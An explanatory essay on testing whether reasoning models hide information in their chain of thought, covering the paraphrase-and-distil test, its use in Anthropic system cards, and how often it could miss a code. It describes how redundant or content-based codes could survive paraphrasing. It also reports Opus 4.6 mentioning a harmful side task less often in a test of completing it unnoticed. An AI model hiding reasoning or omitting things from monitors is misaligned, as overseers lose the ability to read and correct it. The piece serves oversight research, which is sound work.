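Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a public report on the model's abilities and safety, included a section on ruling out encoded reasoning. The next card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, follows Roger's procedure with 11,000 mathematics traces. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased the traces, using a new prompt that made it repeat long stretches of the original less often. The copies then attempted problems from AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, 16 times each, and performed very similarly.

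Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to selected partners, reported the same result. The researchers used 9,000 traces, the same paraphraser and an internal set of mathematics problems. In the same month, Anwar and colleagues wrote that no other leading developer had publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning.

Both cards conclude that any information the paraphraser lost contributed little to the model's performance. This is reasonable if the copy trained on the originals could learn to use that information. The cards then infer that people can probably understand most of the information the models use when reasoning about mathematics. This inference also requires that people can understand whatever a paraphraser preserves. Exceptions would be a code in the content of the reasoning, or a pattern in the wording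 that the paraphraser happened to copy.

Because the test takes a lot of compute, Anthropic ran it on traces from earlier checkpoints of both models. Most of the reinforcement learning had already happened by those checkpoints, and Anthropic expects encoded reasoning to emerge gradually if it emerges at all.

The traces also came only from mathematics problems that the models solved without tools. During the training of Opus 4.6, a technical error let the content of the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. All of these involved requests for long reports on misuse-related subjects. A test on mathematics might well miss any habit those episodes encouraged.

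The Mythos Preview card also warns that a model that uses no hidden code in its reasoning may still leave out things a monitor needs to know. Anthropic had already seen this in Opus 4.6. In a test that gave models a harmful side task to complete without arousing suspicion, Opus 4.6 referred to the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

### Explanations for equal and unequal accuracy

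Anwar and colleagues object that each possible result of the paraphrase-and-distil test has an innocent explanation and a worrying one.

| Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The copies are equally accurate | The traces contained no useful code |
| | The code survived paraphrasing, so both copies could learn it |
| | The copy trained on the originals failed to learn the code |
| The copy trained on paraphrases is less accurate | Paraphrasing removed a useful code |
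| | Paraphrasing removed or damaged ordinary reasoning |
| | The paraphrases were harder to imitate for some other reason |

In their loan-summary experiment, a paraphraser adapted from Roger's left most of the planted codes readable, which supports the possibility that a code survives paraphrasing. But the researchers didn't train new copies on the paraphrased summaries, so they didn't measure how often the complete test would miss a code.

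Equal accuracy is an ambiguous result, but it can still be useful evidence, depending on how often the test misses a code. Suppose that before the test, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a code, and that without a code, accuracy would be equal 95% of the time. If the test misses only 10% of codes, equal accuracy lowers the developer's estimate to less than 3%. If it misses 80%, the estimate falls only to 17%. Neither Roger's study nor the system cards measured how often the test misses a code.

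Equal accuracy also doesn't rule out a code that the model has but doesn't need. Anwar and colleagues describe the test as determining whether a code is necessary for the task. A model might hide information about something other than the problem in its mathematics traces without gaining any accuracy.

### How much encoded reasoning could remain

A commenter asked Roger how to tell whether a model had no code or the paraphraser had failed to break it. Roger answered with a rough upper limit. Roger would be very surprised if the paraphrases had broken less than a fifth of the link between wording and later reasoning, because they looked substantially standardised and random sampling had added variation. If they had broken at least a fifth, the full effect of encoded reasoning could be at most five times the measured difference between the copies, or about 7 points. That is small compared with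 the more than 50 points the model gained from reasoning.

If *G* is the measured difference between the copies and *b* is the fraction of the link that paraphrasing broke, the calculation is

E = G / b

where *E* is the total accuracy that the model gained from encoded reasoning. A limit of 7 points with *b* = 0.2 implies a measured difference of about 1.4 points. Roger said that a difference of around 5 points in a future model would be very concerning. By the same formula, it would allow encoded reasoning to account for 25 points.

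The formula assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the fraction of the link that breaks. Whether it does depends on how the code works. Suppose paraphrasing has an independent 20% chance of removing each stored copy of a hidden step, and the model can recognise and use any copy that remains.

| How the code stores hidden steps | Share of its benefit lost | Total benefit that would produce a 1.4-point difference |
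|---|---|---|
| One copy of each step, and each step helps separately | 20% | 7 points |
| One copy of each of ten steps, all of them needed | 89% | 1.6 points |
| Two copies of each step, either of which is enough | 4% | 35 points |
| Three copies of each step, any of which is enough | 0.8% | 175 points |

Roger's limit is therefore too high for a long chain of fragile steps, because losing any one step ruins the whole chain, and far too low for a redundant code. With three copies of each step, the calculation gives more than 100 points, so the measured difference sets no limit.

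In practice, copies of a step wouldn't always be lost independently. If the code put all three copies in the choice of list style, a paraphraser that standardised lists would remove them together. Spreading them across different features would make the code more robust, but probably also harder for a model to learn.

The estimate of one fifth comes from looking at the paraphrases, so it may be right on average but wrong for the particular feature that carries a code. If the code is in the content, or if the paraphraser merely relabels it, *b* could be zero.

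Sampling error also raises the limit. If each copy's score has an error of one point and the errors are independent, the true difference could plausibly be as high as 4.2 points. Multiplying by five then gives a limit of 21 points instead of 7. The margin of error is probably narrower than this because both copies answered the same questions, but variation between training runs could widen it.

Roger also acknowledged that a small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit. Suppose a model could solve 78% of problems with visible reasoning alone, 70% with encoded reasoning alone and 80% with both. Removing the code would lower the score by only 2 percentage points, even though the model could solve most of the problems with the code alone. The test measures what a code adds to the visible reasoning. What the model could do with the code alone matters more for monitoring,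 and Roger also considered this the more important question.

### Testing the test

Researchers could measure how often the test misses a code by running it on models known to use one. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues did this for a simpler paraphrase test in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples from each of three kinds of puzzle. One version learned from reasoning traces in which numbers and key terms were replaced with other words according to a fixed code, and a comparison version learned from ordinary traces. The puzzles were suitable because another small model solved fewer than 20% of each kind without reasoning and more than 90% with it.

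The researchers then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each model's reasoning and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed. If this probability is *p*₁ after the original reasoning and *p*₂ after the paraphrase, the score is

(log p₂ − log p₁) / −(log p₂ + log p₁)

A score near 0 means the wording made little difference, and a score near −1 means the paraphrase made the answer very unlikely. The score distinguished the model trained on coded reasoning from the comparison model on all three kinds of puzzle. A second paraphraser, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave similar scores.

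The signal was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, most visibly on a puzzle that involved finding the largest connected area in a grid. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to train the model to use the code without losing accuracy, which may have distorted some of the scores. Anthropic expected its results to hold for the final models because it thinks encoded reasoning would build up gradually. That may be right, but the fading signal is a reason to test several checkpoints.

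The score can also exaggerate small effects. A fall in the probability of an answer from 99% to 97% gives a score of −0.50, while a much more serious fall from 90% to 50% gives −0.74. A developer should therefore look at the change in accuracy as well.

This was also an easy case, because the coded reasoning was openly strange and depended on exact words. Researchers could make the paraphrase-and-distil test more informative in the same way, by planting different kinds of codes, including redundant codes and codes in the content, and then running the complete procedure. They would first have to confirm that a base model trained on the original traces had learned the code. If it had, and the copy trained on paraphrases did just as well, the test would have missed the code.

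A comparison with traces known to be free of codes would show how much paraphrasing alone lowers accuracy. Such traces could come from people, or from a model that has had no reinforcement learning. Suppose that paraphrasing lowers accuracy from 80% to 75% for copies trained on the suspect model's traces, and from 70% to 67% for copies trained on the code-free ones. Ordinary damage to the text would then explain about 3 of the 5 points, and a code might explain the other 2. The two sets of traces would need to be similar in length and difficulty, or the paraphraser might damage one more than the other.

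Researchers could also replace the guess of one fifth with measurements by training a program to predict features of the original from the paraphrase, such as its list style or how its sentences opened. If the program did no better than it could without seeing the paraphrase, the paraphraser had removed that feature. Repeating the test with rewriters that change different features would cover more ways of hiding information, but not codes in the content. The steganographic gap is more useful for those.

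If both copies are right about 80% of the time, measuring the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point takes around 12,000 independent answers from each. Sixteen attempts at the same problem give less information than answers to 16 different problems. Training several copies on each set of traces would show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

The choice of task also matters. Roger chose mathematics because reasoning helps a great deal there and developers do a lot of reinforcement learning on it. Pressure to keep reasoning short could reward a compact code, but the model in the 2025 study had a fairly generous length allowance. Roger agreed that shorter allowances would be worth testing, and that it would have been more interesting to study a model trained with a monitor that penalised some of its reasoning.
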